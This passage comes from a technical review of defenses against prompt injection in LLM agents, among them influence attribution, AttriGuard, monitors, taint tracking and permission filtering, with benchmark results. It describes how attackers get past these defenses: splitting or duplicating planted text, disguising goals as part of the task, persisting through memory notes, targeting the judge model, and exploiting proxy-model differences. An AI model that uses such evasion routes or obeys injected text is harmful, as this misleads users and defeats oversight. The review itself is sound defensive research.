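Cleaning everything was about as secure as cleaning only the flagged spans, but measuring influence let the system leave most harmless text alone, which saved time and kept the agent more useful. Even so, the two stronger agents' completion rates on ordinary tasks were six or seven percentage points lower than without a defense.

DoomArena is a harder benchmark, in which another language model plays the attacker. In the 115 retail tasks that Kim and colleagues used, the attacker reads the conversation, plants text tailored to it in the product catalog, and can delete information that the agent needs. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, attacks succeeded 88.9% of the time without a defense and 3.7% with CausalArmor. CausalArmor lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 73.6% to 71.0%. With PIGuard, a classifier trained to recognize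 injections, 5.6% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 55.1% of ordinary tasks. The attacker did not tailor its text to the influence scores, so these results are weak evidence about an attacker who tries to keep the scores low.

#### What the bound requires

Kim and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability that an attack succeeds. If the agent takes $T$ steps and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ malicious actions are possible at each, then

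$$\Pr(\text{attack succeeds}) \le T \cdot |\mathcal{Y}| \cdot e^{-(\beta + \gamma)}$$

The constants come from two assumptions. The first is that, without the sanitized text, the log-probability of the correct action would exceed that of every malicious action by at least $\beta$. The second is that the sanitized text supports the correct action more than any malicious one, by at least $\gamma$. Together they imply that the correct action is at least $e^{\beta+\gamma}$ times as likely as each malicious one. Summing over the malicious actions and the steps then gives the bound.

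With ten steps and five malicious actions, $\beta + \gamma = 3$ gives a bound of 2.49, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The bound falls below 1 only when $\beta + \gamma$ is above 3.9. At $\beta + \gamma = 8$, the bound is about 1.7%, but the correct action must then be about 3,000 times as likely as each malicious one at every step.

The second assumption depends on correct attribution. If the scores miss the span that contains the attacker's instruction, the second model never cleans that span, and there is no reason to expect a positive $\gamma$. The first assumption may also fail, because the missed instruction is still in the context where the proof measures $\beta$. The researchers support the assumptions with the agents' success on ordinary tasks and the lower influence of injected spans after cleaning, but neither result gives a value for $\beta$ or $\gamma$.

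It is also unclear what should count toward $|\mathcal{Y}|$. In the paper, it is the number of malicious tools, but a payment to a supplier and a payment to a thief use the same tool. If each of 1,000 possible account numbers counts as a separate action, the bound at $\beta + \gamma = 8$ rises from 1.7% to more than 300%, so it no longer limits anything.

### AttriGuard

An invoice can influence a payment by supplying the account number or by telling the agent to pay. Removing the invoice takes away both influences. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, try to weaken only the second. Let $H$ be the agent's history, and let $H^{(0)}$ be an ideal version in which the tool results keep their information but can no longer direct the agent. They define the control effect of the tool results on a proposed call $c$ as

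$$\mathrm{CE}(c) = \log p(c \mid H) - \log p(c \mid H^{(0)})$$

This has the same form as a leave-one-out score, except that the comparison prompt contains rewritten text instead of a gap. Nobody can construct $H^{(0)}$ exactly, and many commercial interfaces hide the probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison by running the agent a second time:

1. A language model rewrites the tool results. It turns code-like structures into plain sentences and commands into third-person descriptions. An order to pay an invoice, for example, becomes a remark that the text calls for payment.
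2. The agent chooses its next action again from the rewritten results. Its earlier actions stay the same, so that small differences between the two runs don't build up.
3. AttriGuard looks for the original call among the calls from the second run. If none uses the same tool, it blocks the original. If one has the same tool and the same arguments, the original goes ahead. If only the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the original fits the user's task.

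After a block, the agent receives an empty result with a warning and continues. The rewritten text is used only for the comparison, because executing calls based on it would lose useful details. When He and colleagues executed such calls with GPT-4.1 mini, the agent completed 62% of ordinary tasks, compared with 71% for the standard design.

In the paper's main AgentDojo comparison, AttriGuard stopped every attack from four standard templates. Without it, those attacks succeeded 16.9% of the time on average against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.5% against Llama 3.3 70B. With AttriGuard, Gemini completed nine more of the 92 ordinary tasks and Llama five fewer. CaMeL, which plans an agent's actions before it reads any outside text, also stopped every attack, but with it Gemini completed only 38% of ordinary tasks and Llama only 37%. AttriGuard roughly tripled the running time, to 32 seconds per task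 with Gemini and 41 with Llama.

When the researchers' rewriting only flattened code-like structures and left commands in place, 12% of attacks against GPT-4.1 mini succeeded. Requiring identical arguments, without a judge, kept the attack success rate at zero but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 71% to 65%.

#### Attacks that look like part of the task

He et al. left 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases out of their tests. In some, the attacker only wanted to change what the agent wrote. In others, the user had handed a decision over to untrusted content, for example by asking the agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker could edit. Anything the attacker adds to the list then becomes part of the user's request. They say attribution can't solve this problem.

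The same problem appeared in a test where an attacker who knew how AttriGuard worked was allowed 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in four cases with Gemini and six with Llama. In every successful case, the goal was to make the agent visit a particular website. A remark that the site had more information was enough to make the visit seem useful for the task, so the attacker didn't need a command. The second run proposed the visit too, so AttriGuard allowed it.

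MELON, an earlier guardrail, did much worse against this attacker, who succeeded in 82% of the cases with Gemini. MELON hides the user's task in its second run and flags any call the agent still makes. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about results on familiar benchmarks. On the existing test cases it selected, no attack succeeded with any defense setting, because the agent's model was recent. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defense, 20% with MELON and 2.5% with CaMeL. These percentages would fit a test of 40 cases, where the difference between 17.5% and 20% is one case, so MELON probably made no difference.

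### The objection that influence is not authority

Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice. If the user types Alice's account number, the request has most of the influence on the transfer. If the agent has to look the number up, the banking tool's result has much more influence. The user chose Alice in both cases, so the transfers are equally authorized. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) argue that guardrails confuse the second transfer with an attack that sends the money to someone else.

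To test this, they constructed 24 cases, six each for sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a Slack workspace and adding someone to a calendar event. In each case, they kept the action and its intended effect the same and changed only the source of one necessary value, from the user to a legitimate tool. They also created a matching unauthorized action, such as a transfer to Mallory instead of Alice. They scored the actions with CausalArmor's method, which compares the influence of the user's request with that of the untrusted text. A lower score means the action looks more like an attack.

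| Result | Scored by Llama 3.3 70B | Scored by Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Average change when a tool supplies the value | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Cases that moved toward "attack" | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average score of the unauthorized action, relative to the authorized one that used the tool | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Authorized actions flagged at $\tau = 0$ | 30 of 48 | 35 of 48 |
| Unauthorized actions flagged at $\tau = 0$ | 36 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
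| Unauthorized actions caught if no authorized action may be flagged | 12 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

Changing the source of the value, a harmless change, made all 24 cases look more like attacks with both scoring models. On average, it also moved the score farther than making the action unauthorized did, by 0.65 with Llama and 0.50 with Gemma. This was less consistent with Gemma, where the harmless change had the larger effect in only 14 of the 24 cases. Unauthorized actions scored lower on average, so the scores contain some information about attacks, but no threshold separated authorized from unauthorized actions well. A threshold that avoided every false alarm missed 75% of the unauthorized actions with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma.

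The scores measure influence correctly. A model can't guess an account number, so removing whichever source supplies it makes the transfer much less likely. Ahad and colleagues traced at least 96% of the change in score to the value they had moved.

Removing all the untrusted documents at once solves the problem of duplicates, but it wouldn't help here. Without the tool's result, the transfer to Alice is nearly impossible, even though it is exactly what the user asked for. An ablation can provide evidence that an action didn't depend on untrusted text, but when the action did depend on it, the ablation can't show whether the user had permitted that.

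Such dependence also occurs in ordinary benchmark tasks. Ahad and colleagues examined 29 privileged decisions from 25 harmless tasks. The user's request had more influence than the tool results in 75% of cases where the user had supplied the necessary value, and in 17% of cases where the agent had to find it.

#### AttriGuard in the same tests

AttriGuard should handle the transfer to Alice better, because rewriting a tool result leaves the account number in place. It allowed every harmless run that Ahad and colleagues tried, but its results were much less clear when outside text contradicted the user.

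| Result | Authorized action | Unauthorized action |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 240 | 240 |
| Second run produced the identical call, so it went ahead | 70 (29.2%) | 138 (57.5%) |
| Call reached the judge | 169 | 101 |
| Judge blocked the call | 112 of 169 (66%) | 86 of 101 (85%) |
| AttriGuard blocked the call, in total | 113 (47.1%) | 87 (36.3%) |

The judge was stricter with unauthorized calls, but more than half of them never reached it. One possible reason, which the study doesn't establish, is that the rewriting preserves facts and so can preserve a false recipient too. The difference in total block rates could also be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from blocking unauthorized actions 36 percentage points less often than authorized ones to blocking them 15 points more often. But a useful guardrail should block far more unauthorized actions than authorized ones, and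 AttriGuard did not clearly do so.

A blocked agent can try something else, however, and AttriGuard did much better when Ahad and colleagues let whole tasks run to the end, in 420 runs across 14 benchmark tasks. When outside text contradicted the user, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard (24.3%) and in 2 of 70 with it (2.9%). The user's intended outcome became more common, rising from 38 to 47 of 70 runs, although this increase could be due to chance. When outside text agreed with the user, the intended outcome became less common, falling from 60 runs to 52. The researchers had predicted the opposite, that AttriGuard would interfere more with the intended outcome when the text contradicted the user.

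With contradictory text, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorized calls, and the agent still did what the user wanted in 12 of those runs. It also mistakenly blocked nine authorized calls, and the agent did not recover in any of those runs.

The researchers also found a fault in the version of AttriGuard they tested. If every result in a batch was empty after AttriGuard intervened, the next batch of calls could run without a check. This affected 18 of 168 privileged calls, and two of those 18 had the unauthorized effect. The defended runs produced only two unauthorized outcomes, so the fault may account for both. A small change to the code restored the check.

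#### How much the study can support

The 24 cases are too few, and too deliberately constructed, to show how often guardrails make this mistake in practice. CausalArmor's code was unavailable, so Ahad and colleagues rebuilt the scoring from the published description. In a calibration test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.4% of attacks succeeded against their version, while the original paper reports 0.4% to 0.6% for the same model, so the rebuilt version may differ from the original in some important way. The live test also used a single fixed instruction to contradict the user, and an attacker who adapted to AttriGuard might have succeeded more often.

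The central finding depends less on these details, because any score that compares the request's influence with a tool result's influence will change when a necessary value moves from one to the other.

### Using influence to prompt a second check

Kim and colleagues could reply that CausalArmor never decides from influence alone whether an action may proceed. A flag only sends the tool result to the cleaning model, which is supposed to keep Alice's account number, so the transfer can still go ahead. The reconstruction partly supports this. The defense activated in 18 of 26 harmless privileged decisions and cleaned 53 of 96 tool results, adding an average of about 2.4 seconds per activation, which would mostly be a nuisance. But if the system cleans more than half of the harmless tool results it examines, it loses much of its advantage over cleaning everything, and the security of the transfer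 then depends on whether the cleaning model can distinguish facts from instructions.

A defender of AttriGuard could reply that it already distinguishes information from control and excludes full delegation from the start. AttriGuard also suggests asking the user to confirm a suspicious call instead of blocking it. This would help in the nine runs where the agent never recovered from a mistaken block, but frequent requests would bring back the problem of users approving calls without reading them.

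A more general reply is to use influence to choose what to examine, and to make the decision by other means. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses attention weights to find the parts of the context that mattered most for a proposed action. By default, it selects three passages of 210 tokens each. A small language model trained as a monitor then reads these passages along with the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules. Under one rule, an instruction is harmless if the task requires it. Štorek and colleagues tested GIF in a similar role, using it to choose which spans a judge model would read.

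In a sample of 200 AgentDojo cases with GPT-4o mini, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%. The monitor seems to account for most of the reduction in attacks. When Wang and colleagues skipped the attention step, which selects passages, and gave the monitor the whole context, attack success on AgentDojo was the same and the agent completed 70% of ordinary tasks. Selecting passages helped a little on some long documents. In a code-completion test, for example, direct attacks succeeded 3% of the time with selection and 10% without it.

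The monitor usually distinguished authorized from unauthorized actions when the outside text agreed with the user, but not when the text contradicted the user. In the 24 cases that Ahad and colleagues constructed, it flagged 4 authorized and 21 unauthorized actions when the text agreed, and all 24 of each when it contradicted. Contradictory text may well deserve a warning, but the warning doesn't help decide whether the user wanted the proposed action. In a separate test on 200 attacked inputs, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 16% to zero, but the share of tasks completed also fell from 60% to 28%. After a flag, the software in that test discarded the pending calls and earlier tool results, so the agent lost legitimate information too.

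A second check is useful only if the dangerous actions reach it. If CausalArmor's comparison at $\tau = 0$ had triggered the second check in the 24 cases, a quarter of the unauthorized actions would have skipped it with Llama as the scorer, and a twelfth with Gemma. AttriGuard's judge missed more than half of the unauthorized calls for a similar reason. Wang and colleagues suggest a safer trigger, running the monitor whenever the agent proposes a call to a tool on a list of risky tools. Influence then affects only which text the monitor sees. Each check takes about eight seconds, so this is practical for payments but not for every file an agent reads.

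In some tasks, an influence trigger would fire nearly every time. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) consider an agent that a user has asked to choose and install a software package. The request names no package, so the catalog will probably influence the choice more than the request does, whether the choice is good or bad. In their attack, a publisher writes in its own package description that a competing package is no longer maintained. The statement is false but contains no instruction, so a monitor that looks for commands finds none. In their main test, the attack succeeded in all 72 cases.

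Their alternative is to check whether the publisher is entitled to make the claim. A publisher may describe its own package but may not declare a competitor's abandoned, and the catalog already records who owns each package. When they used this check to decide which descriptions to act on, it stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had succeeded without it and interfered with none of 348 honest choices. The check doesn't depend on how much the description influenced the agent, but it can't catch a publisher that lies about its own package.

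## How can an adversary make a document's influence look smaller or larger?

Anyone who can get a document into the prompt also chooses its wording, which can make an influence estimate understate or overstate the document's true effect on the completion. The harm from such an error depends on whether the document is secret or untrusted.

| Error | Secret document | Untrusted document |
|---|---|---|
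| Influence understated | The answer gets too permissive a label, and people without clearance read the secret | The document's author steers an answer or action that the system treats as trusted |
| Influence overstated | The system withholds an answer from people who should have it | The system blocks a legitimate action, or an investigator blames an innocent document |

The first row applies in full only to systems that keep the original completion, because regeneration keeps the removed text out of the new completion. An adversary can also distort the score of a document they didn't write. Each document's score depends on what else is in the prompt, so someone who plants a web page can change the score of the staff handbook or the office-closure memo.

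Researchers first studied this kind of deception in a setting where the model's owner deceives an auditor. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a company that must let an auditor examine a discriminatory model. LIME, of which ContextCite is a variant, and SHAP, of which KernelSHAP is a version, explain a decision by running the model on altered inputs. These inputs look unusual enough for a program to recognize, so the company can answer them with a harmless model and use the discriminatory one on real people. With context documents, the operator wants an accurate estimate, and the adversary is an outsider who writes a document but cannot change the model or the measurement method. The outsider therefore has to exploit differences between what the method measures and the influence that matters.

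### Influence that several documents share

Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when a document is removed, so documents that can replace each other get low scores, as the two web pages with the same deadline did. An adversary can easily exploit this by repeating the same content in several documents. Wang and colleagues planted five texts that could each produce a false answer in their TracLLM tests, and leave-one-out found only 13% to 34% of the malicious passages, depending on the dataset. When they repeated the comparison for AttnTrace with a different small model, Qwen 2 7B, leave-one-out found 20% to 49%.

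Testing each document alone has the opposite weakness. It measures whether a document is sufficient by itself, so it misses documents that work only in combination. The TracLLM paper describes an attack on GPT-4o mini that was split between two texts, neither of which was enough alone. Testing one text at a time found 14% of the texts that carried injected instructions and 36% of those that spread false information. The TracLLM method, which also tests combinations, found 95% and 91%.

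AttnTrace also tests an attack that divides instructions into four parts scattered through a long document. Its method found 77% to 87% of the parts, while RAGOrigin, an earlier tracing method that scores each text separately, found only 28% to 37%, although it had matched AttnTrace on ordinary injections. The test left out the user's instruction because current models mostly resisted the divided attack when that instruction was present. The figures therefore measure how well the methods trace such an attack, but not how dangerous it is.

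### A proxy model that reacts differently

A score computed on a proxy model measures a document's influence on the proxy, which can differ from its influence on the agent's model. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to make a harmful tool call, which the agent's model usually follows and the proxy mostly ignores. The agent's model makes the call with probability 0.90 when the page is in the prompt and 0.001 when it isn't, for a leave-one-out score of 6.8. On the proxy, the two probabilities might be 0.0012 and 0.001, for a score of 0.18. That score is accurate for the proxy, but an access decision based on it would clear a page that controlled the agent. If the proxy is an open model, an attacker can also run it and check a document's score before publishing.

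Proxies have worked well against ordinary attacks. AttnTrace used Llama 3.1 8B to trace injected instructions in answers from six closed models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. This identified 87% to 92% of the malicious passages, compared with 93% when Llama had also written the answers. Removing the five highest-scoring passages reduced attack success to 3% or less on all six models. But the attacks were not designed to exploit differences between Llama and the models that wrote the answers. AttnTrace also tested an attacker who knew about the method, but that test did not use a proxy, because Llama both wrote and traced the answers.

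### Influence that outlasts the document

On Monday the assistant reads an outside web page that says travel claims go through a certain website, and it saves this in its memory as a note. On Thursday the manager asks it to submit a claim, and the prompt contains the note but not the page. Removing documents from Thursday's prompt can at most show that the note influenced the output. If the system trusts the assistant's own notes, the page's author has steered an action that the system treats as trusted.

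The same thing happens within a single session when the assistant summarizes a page and the software then drops the page to save space. It also happens when the agent's earlier reasoning repeats an attacker's claim, which is why CausalArmor deletes that reasoning.

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built an auditing program called NeuroTaint to follow such chains. It works from a log of what the agent did:

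1. It records tool calls and memory operations in a graph that links each piece of text to its sources. When the agent saves text to memory, NeuroTaint saves the source labels with it, and it restores them when a later session retrieves the text.
2. When the agent makes a privileged call, NeuroTaint checks whether material from any linked source appears in it. It looks for a unique marker that it had added to the source, then for shared sequences of characters, and then for similar meaning, first in the source as a whole and then in smaller chunks.
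3. If it finds nothing, it replaces a source with a neutral placeholder and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call.

The third step is for sources that change what the agent does without leaving any text in the call, such as a search result that redirects it to another tool.

Cai and colleagues tested the program on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios they built in 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, a source influences a later privileged call, and in the other half, both occur but are unrelated. They compared the program with FIDES, Costa and colleagues' label-tracking system.

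| Scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Influence only on the choice of action | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Influence through repeated paraphrase | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Other real influence | 88 | 87 | 55 |
| No influence, but the same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| No influence, and the model could know the content already | 6 | 1 | 3 |
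| Other cases without influence | 180 | 1 | 94 |

Overall, 92% of NeuroTaint's alarms were correct, and it found 94% of the real cases. For FIDES, the figures were 50% and 54%. The largest gap is in the first row, where FIDES lost its labels when a session ended.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers set up the comparison. FIDES raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and looks more like an integration problem than a problem with tracking labels. NeuroTaint's settings also include a stricter similarity threshold, 0.95 instead of 0.60, for what the paper calls "safe-control policies". If those policies covered the scenarios without influence, the stricter threshold partly explains the low number of false alarms. A deployed system could not apply the threshold this way because it would not know in advance which cases were harmless.

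The researchers fixed TaintBench's scenarios before comparing the detectors, so the benchmark contains no attacker who adapts to NeuroTaint. Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses came from paraphrase or delayed reuse that had weakened the resemblance to the source, and an adversary could try to weaken it deliberately. NeuroTaint's third step also replaces sources one at a time, so it can miss the influence of two saved notes that contain the same information.

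The most dependable part of the design is probably the first step, which does not measure influence. If every saved note kept the labels of its sources and the system treated those labels strictly, the system would catch all 30 cases in the first row, but label creep would increase. NeuroTaint's later steps try to identify which inherited labels matter. These steps run after the agent has acted, so they can be used to explain a payment but not to prevent it.

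### Text aimed at the model that measures

Some methods ask a language model to judge influence, and that model may also read the attacker's text. TracLLM tested this approach by asking GPT-4o to name the passages that supported a false answer. On three datasets, GPT-4o found 78% to 88% of the planted documents. When the documents also contained an instruction aimed at the citation step, it found only 37% to 55%, even though the documents affected the answer as much as before.

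AttriGuard uses language models both to rewrite tool results and to judge whether a call fits the user's task. In He and colleagues' adaptive tests, the attacker tried to manipulate both models directly but never succeeded, which the researchers attribute to the models' narrow inputs. The judge receives the user's task and the competing tool calls, but not the web page or email behind them. By contrast, NeuroTaint's judge compares the agent's original history, which still contains the suspicious text, with the altered one. None of the TaintBench scenario types tests instructions aimed at that judge.

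### Documents that block a better label

Siddiqui and colleagues' search gives an answer a more permissive label only if the permitted documents make its exact words likely enough. An outside page can prevent this by changing the phrasing. Suppose the page leads the assistant to answer "30 calendar days after return" instead of "30 days after the trip ends". The handbook supports the deadline in both versions. If the answer has eight tokens with probability 0.9 each, and removing the page lowers two of them to 0.05, the perplexity rises from 1.11 to 2.29. This increase of 1.18 is far above a tolerance of 0.2, so the answer stays untrusted. The page did influence the words, but the test overstates its influence on the deadline.

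A contradictory document can also end the search early, as the outdated internal guide did. These errors don't leak information, but someone who only wants to obstruct an organization could use them to make its assistant's answers hard to share. Agents are more vulnerable to obstruction because a mistaken block can end the task, as it did in Ahad and colleagues' tests of AttriGuard.

### Documents that draw credit without deciding anything

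NeuroTaint flagged all 14 scenarios in which the source and the call only shared a topic. Its check for similar meaning can't tell whether one text led to the other, and two texts about travel claims are similar in meaning either way. A stranger's page could therefore be flagged as a source of an answer that came entirely from the handbook.

A second review can correct some of these errors. Cai and colleagues gave the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged to other language models, which decided whether each action was unsafe. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed all 16 false alarms and 8 of the 187 real cases. GPT-4.1 mini also dismissed all 16 false alarms, but it dismissed 61 real cases too. Cai and colleagues had instructed the reviewing models to treat the benchmark's test markers as sensitive content, which made the task easier than it would be with real data.

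A method that returns a fixed number of passages will include innocent ones whenever there are fewer malicious passages than places on the list. TracLLM returns five passages by default. When researchers planted a single malicious instruction, TracLLM usually found it, but only 24% of the passages it returned were malicious. With a single false document, the figure was 18%. An investigator who deleted all five sources would therefore usually delete more innocent sources than malicious ones.

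Even a document with no malicious content can be necessary for a harmful action. Suppose an attacker injects a message instructing the agent to email the closure memo to a stranger. The agent almost certainly wouldn't send that email if either the message or the memo were missing, so leave-one-out gives both a high score. Both scores are accurate, but an investigator can't use them to determine which document contained the instruction.

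### Attackers who know the method

Most tests of influence methods use attacks that try to control the model but not to avoid detection. Two of the systems have also been tested against attackers who knew how the systems worked.

| | AttnTrace | AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knew | The model's internals, the instruction and the whole context | The user's task, how the defense works, and what it did after each attempt, including which calls it blocked |
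| What the attacker could do | Add one text after ten clean documents, and refine part of it over as many as 10,000 steps | Change text in tool results, with 200 attempts per case |
| Size of the test | 50 questions | 61 cases for each of two models |
| Result | The attack produced the false answer on 94% or 98% of questions, depending on which part the attacker refined, and AttnTrace named the planted text every time | The attack succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% with Llama 3.3 70B |

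The AttnTrace result suggests that an attacker's two goals, reducing the model's attention to a planted text and getting the model to obey it, partly conflict. When the attacker tried only to reduce attention, the attack's success rate fell from 90% to 28% in one version and from 80% to 62% in the other. When the attacker pursued both goals, the planted text still received about three times as much attention as clean text.

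The test also helped the attacker by limiting the defender to attention from a single layer of the network. In other respects it was easier for the defender. The attacker planted only one text, so the attention wasn't split among copies. The attacker also tried to reduce a simpler average than the score AttnTrace computes, so an attack on the score itself might do better. And each version had only 47 to 49 successful attacks, so even if the defender missed none of them, the true miss rate could still be about 6%.

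AttriGuard's test covered a wider range of attacks, because a language model kept proposing new texts based on how the defense behaved. AttriGuard, MELON and PromptArmor had all stopped every standard attack on the same 61 cases run with Gemini. When the attacker could adapt and had 500 attempts per case, MELON failed in 90% of cases, PromptArmor in 31% and AttriGuard in 6.6%.

That is good evidence that AttriGuard's resistance does not depend on a small budget for this kind of search. It doesn't rule out a better search, and He and colleagues state that the system is not provably robust. Four successes in 61 cases are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 16%. In every successful attack, the goal was a website visit that passed for part of the user's task, so a set of cases with more goals like that would probably give a higher rate. The researchers also used stronger rewriting than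 in their main tests. On GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 71% to 68%, so the best security and usefulness figures come from different settings.

Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM's search finds every responsible text under certain conditions, and they infer that an attacker cannot easily make a text both effective and hard to trace. They also tested five existing styles of injection. Removing the five passages that TracLLM identified reduced attack success from 57–86% to 2–4%. However, those attacks were not designed to avoid TracLLM, and an attacker who knows the proof's conditions can look for cases where they don't hold.

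### Which methods fail together

Combining methods helps when they fail for different reasons. The table shows what to expect of each method, based on its definition and, where available, the tests above.

| Reason for a low score | Remove one document | Test one document alone | Shapley values | Attention (AttnTrace) | Remove all untrusted documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies replace each other | Misses | Finds | Finds, with the credit divided | Finds | Finds |
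| Parts work only together | Finds | Misses | Finds | Mostly finds | Finds |
| Both at once | Misses | Misses | Finds, with the credit divided | Unclear | Finds |
| The proxy reacts differently | Can miss | Can miss | Can miss | Can miss | Can miss |
| The source has left the prompt | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |

In the third row, a harmful action needs two pieces of text, and each piece appears in two documents. Removing any one document changes nothing, and no document is enough alone, so the first two methods both give all four documents a score of zero. Each document's Shapley value is a quarter of the total effect, so a system that compares each document with a fixed cutoff could still approve all four. The method in the last column avoids this as long as every copy is labeled untrusted.

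TracLLM combines the first three methods by giving each text the highest of its three scores. In the TracLLM paper's tests, no single method was best in every setting, and the combination did about as well as the best one or better. Using the highest score makes a document's influence harder to understate, because all three scores would have to be too low, but easier to overstate, because one score that is too high is enough. If each method gave high scores to 5% of documents that had little influence, and the errors were independent, the combination would do so for about 14% of them.

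The errors in the last two rows are not independent. All three of TracLLM's methods use the same model's probabilities for the same prompt, so if the proxy ignores an instruction or the source is gone, another method of this kind adds no new evidence.

Adding a different kind of check can help. In the AttnTrace paper's tests, DataSentinel, a program that detects injected instructions, wrongly flagged every clean document when given long texts. When it read only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, false alarms fell to 6%. It then missed up to 21% of attacks, depending on their style, partly because it could no longer catch anything that AttnTrace had left out. Neither program would have found a web page that the agent read on Monday and no longer had in its prompt on Thursday. To find that page, the system needs a record of where the agent's notes came from.

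## What protection remains when the estimate is wrong?

An influence method that passes all 300 tests could still have a true miss rate of about 1%, because a method with that rate has a 5% chance ($0.99^{300}$) of passing them all. At that rate, it would miss about 100 of every 10,000 answers that a restricted document influenced. Researchers would need about 30,000 tests without a miss to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is at most one in 10,000. The tests of AttnTrace and AttriGuard against informed attackers used 50 questions and 61 cases per model, respectively.

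The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that later answers resemble the tested ones. An attacker who chooses the inputs can break the second assumption by trying many versions of a web page in private and publishing one that the method misses. The miss rate for that page is then 100%. Even an attacker who can only guess benefits from repeated attempts. At a 1% miss rate, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

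Some designs keep their guarantee however wrong the estimate is. Regeneration, for example, protects the wording of an answer because the excluded documents are not in the model's context when it generates that answer. The alternatives below also work without an estimate, but each makes the system less useful in a different way.

### Filtering by permission before retrieval

If the system knows who will read an answer, it can exclude everything those people may not read before the search begins. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, state this precisely. Let $\ell(d)$ be the set of people who may read document $d$, and let $U$ be the people who will read the answer. The retriever searches only

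$$D_U = \{d \in D : U \subseteq \ell(d)\}$$

and the model answers from what it finds there. Two collections with the same $D_U$ produce the same distribution of answers, whatever else they contain, so the system satisfies noninterference. This requires that nobody trained the model on restricted documents. The same filter works for integrity if it admits only documents from trusted sources.

Wutschitz and colleagues tested how much the permitted documents help. They had GPT-3 predict the abstracts of journal articles from their opening words, with access only to articles that the abstract's authors could all read. In one dataset, perplexity was 10.9 without any documents, 9.7 with the authors' other articles, and 7.8 when the model could also retrieve the article itself. Training the model on the whole collection, with no protection, lowered it only to 10.6. Restricting access therefore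 preserved most of the benefit here, because the useful documents were usually ones that the authors could read.

The benefit shrinks as the audience grows, since adding a reader can only remove documents from $D_U$. The system also needs the list of readers in advance. If the manager later wants to forward an answer to someone else, the system has to generate a new one for the larger group.

The filter's protection depends on accurate permission lists, because it enforces mistakes in them as reliably as correct entries. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that controlled access in an imaginary clinic by reading labels, never the request or the documents. The program followed its policy for all 2,520 combinations of 24 people and 105 documents. When language models wrote the labels, in seven configurations, they judged a document's sensitivity correctly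 78% to 86% of the time, but one configuration reproduced the list of permitted roles for only 23% of documents. Labeling the same documents five times with an identical prompt changed between 13 and 124 access decisions, depending on the configuration. On 214 disclosures from court cases about HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, the most accurate configuration allowed 11 of the 20 that the law prohibits.

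### Passing on every label and checking each action

It is often unclear in advance who will see an agent's work or which tools the agent will need. The agent can instead read whatever the user may read, pass on every label, and let ordinary software check each tool call. The simplest version blocks many calls, and several systems try to restore some of the lost functionality.

#### FIDES

FIDES, the agent system by Costa and colleagues, keeps data with restrictive labels out of the model's prompt until the model needs it. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. If a user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague, the agent can pass the variable to the messaging tool without reading the emails. The emails' text is still untrusted, but it did not influence the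 decision to send them or the choice of recipient.

When the agent has to know what the text says, FIDES can ask a second model, which has no tools, to read the variable and answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer to "does this email request a meeting?" carries at most one bit of information, and an operator may decide that one bit of untrusted influence is acceptable.

The table shows the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed. These tests didn't use the fixed formats.

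| System | Office work | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic agent, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Variables recovered much of the lost usefulness in three of the four areas. In travel, the policies already blocked little without them, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

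Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against the basic agent without checks and none against FIDES with them. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers excluded cases where the software blocked the action, the policy allowed it, or the attacker changed only the text of an answer. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy. An email can still cause the second model to write an empty summary, and FIDES will deliver it unless the policy also requires trusted arguments.

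Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent inferences about secret data from the agent's choice of tools. Preventing them would require full noninterference, and the agent could then use almost no tools with publicly visible effects after using one that might read secret data.

#### Planning before reading: CaMeL and SPA

CaMeL separates the model that plans from the text that might mislead it. *SPA* describes a design in which one model turns the user's request into code before it sees any outside data, and another model, which can't change the code, interprets the tool results. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy that checks this record. An injected command can't change the plan, but a plan to pay an invoice can still pick up a thief's account number, so the protection depends on how good the payment tool's policy is.

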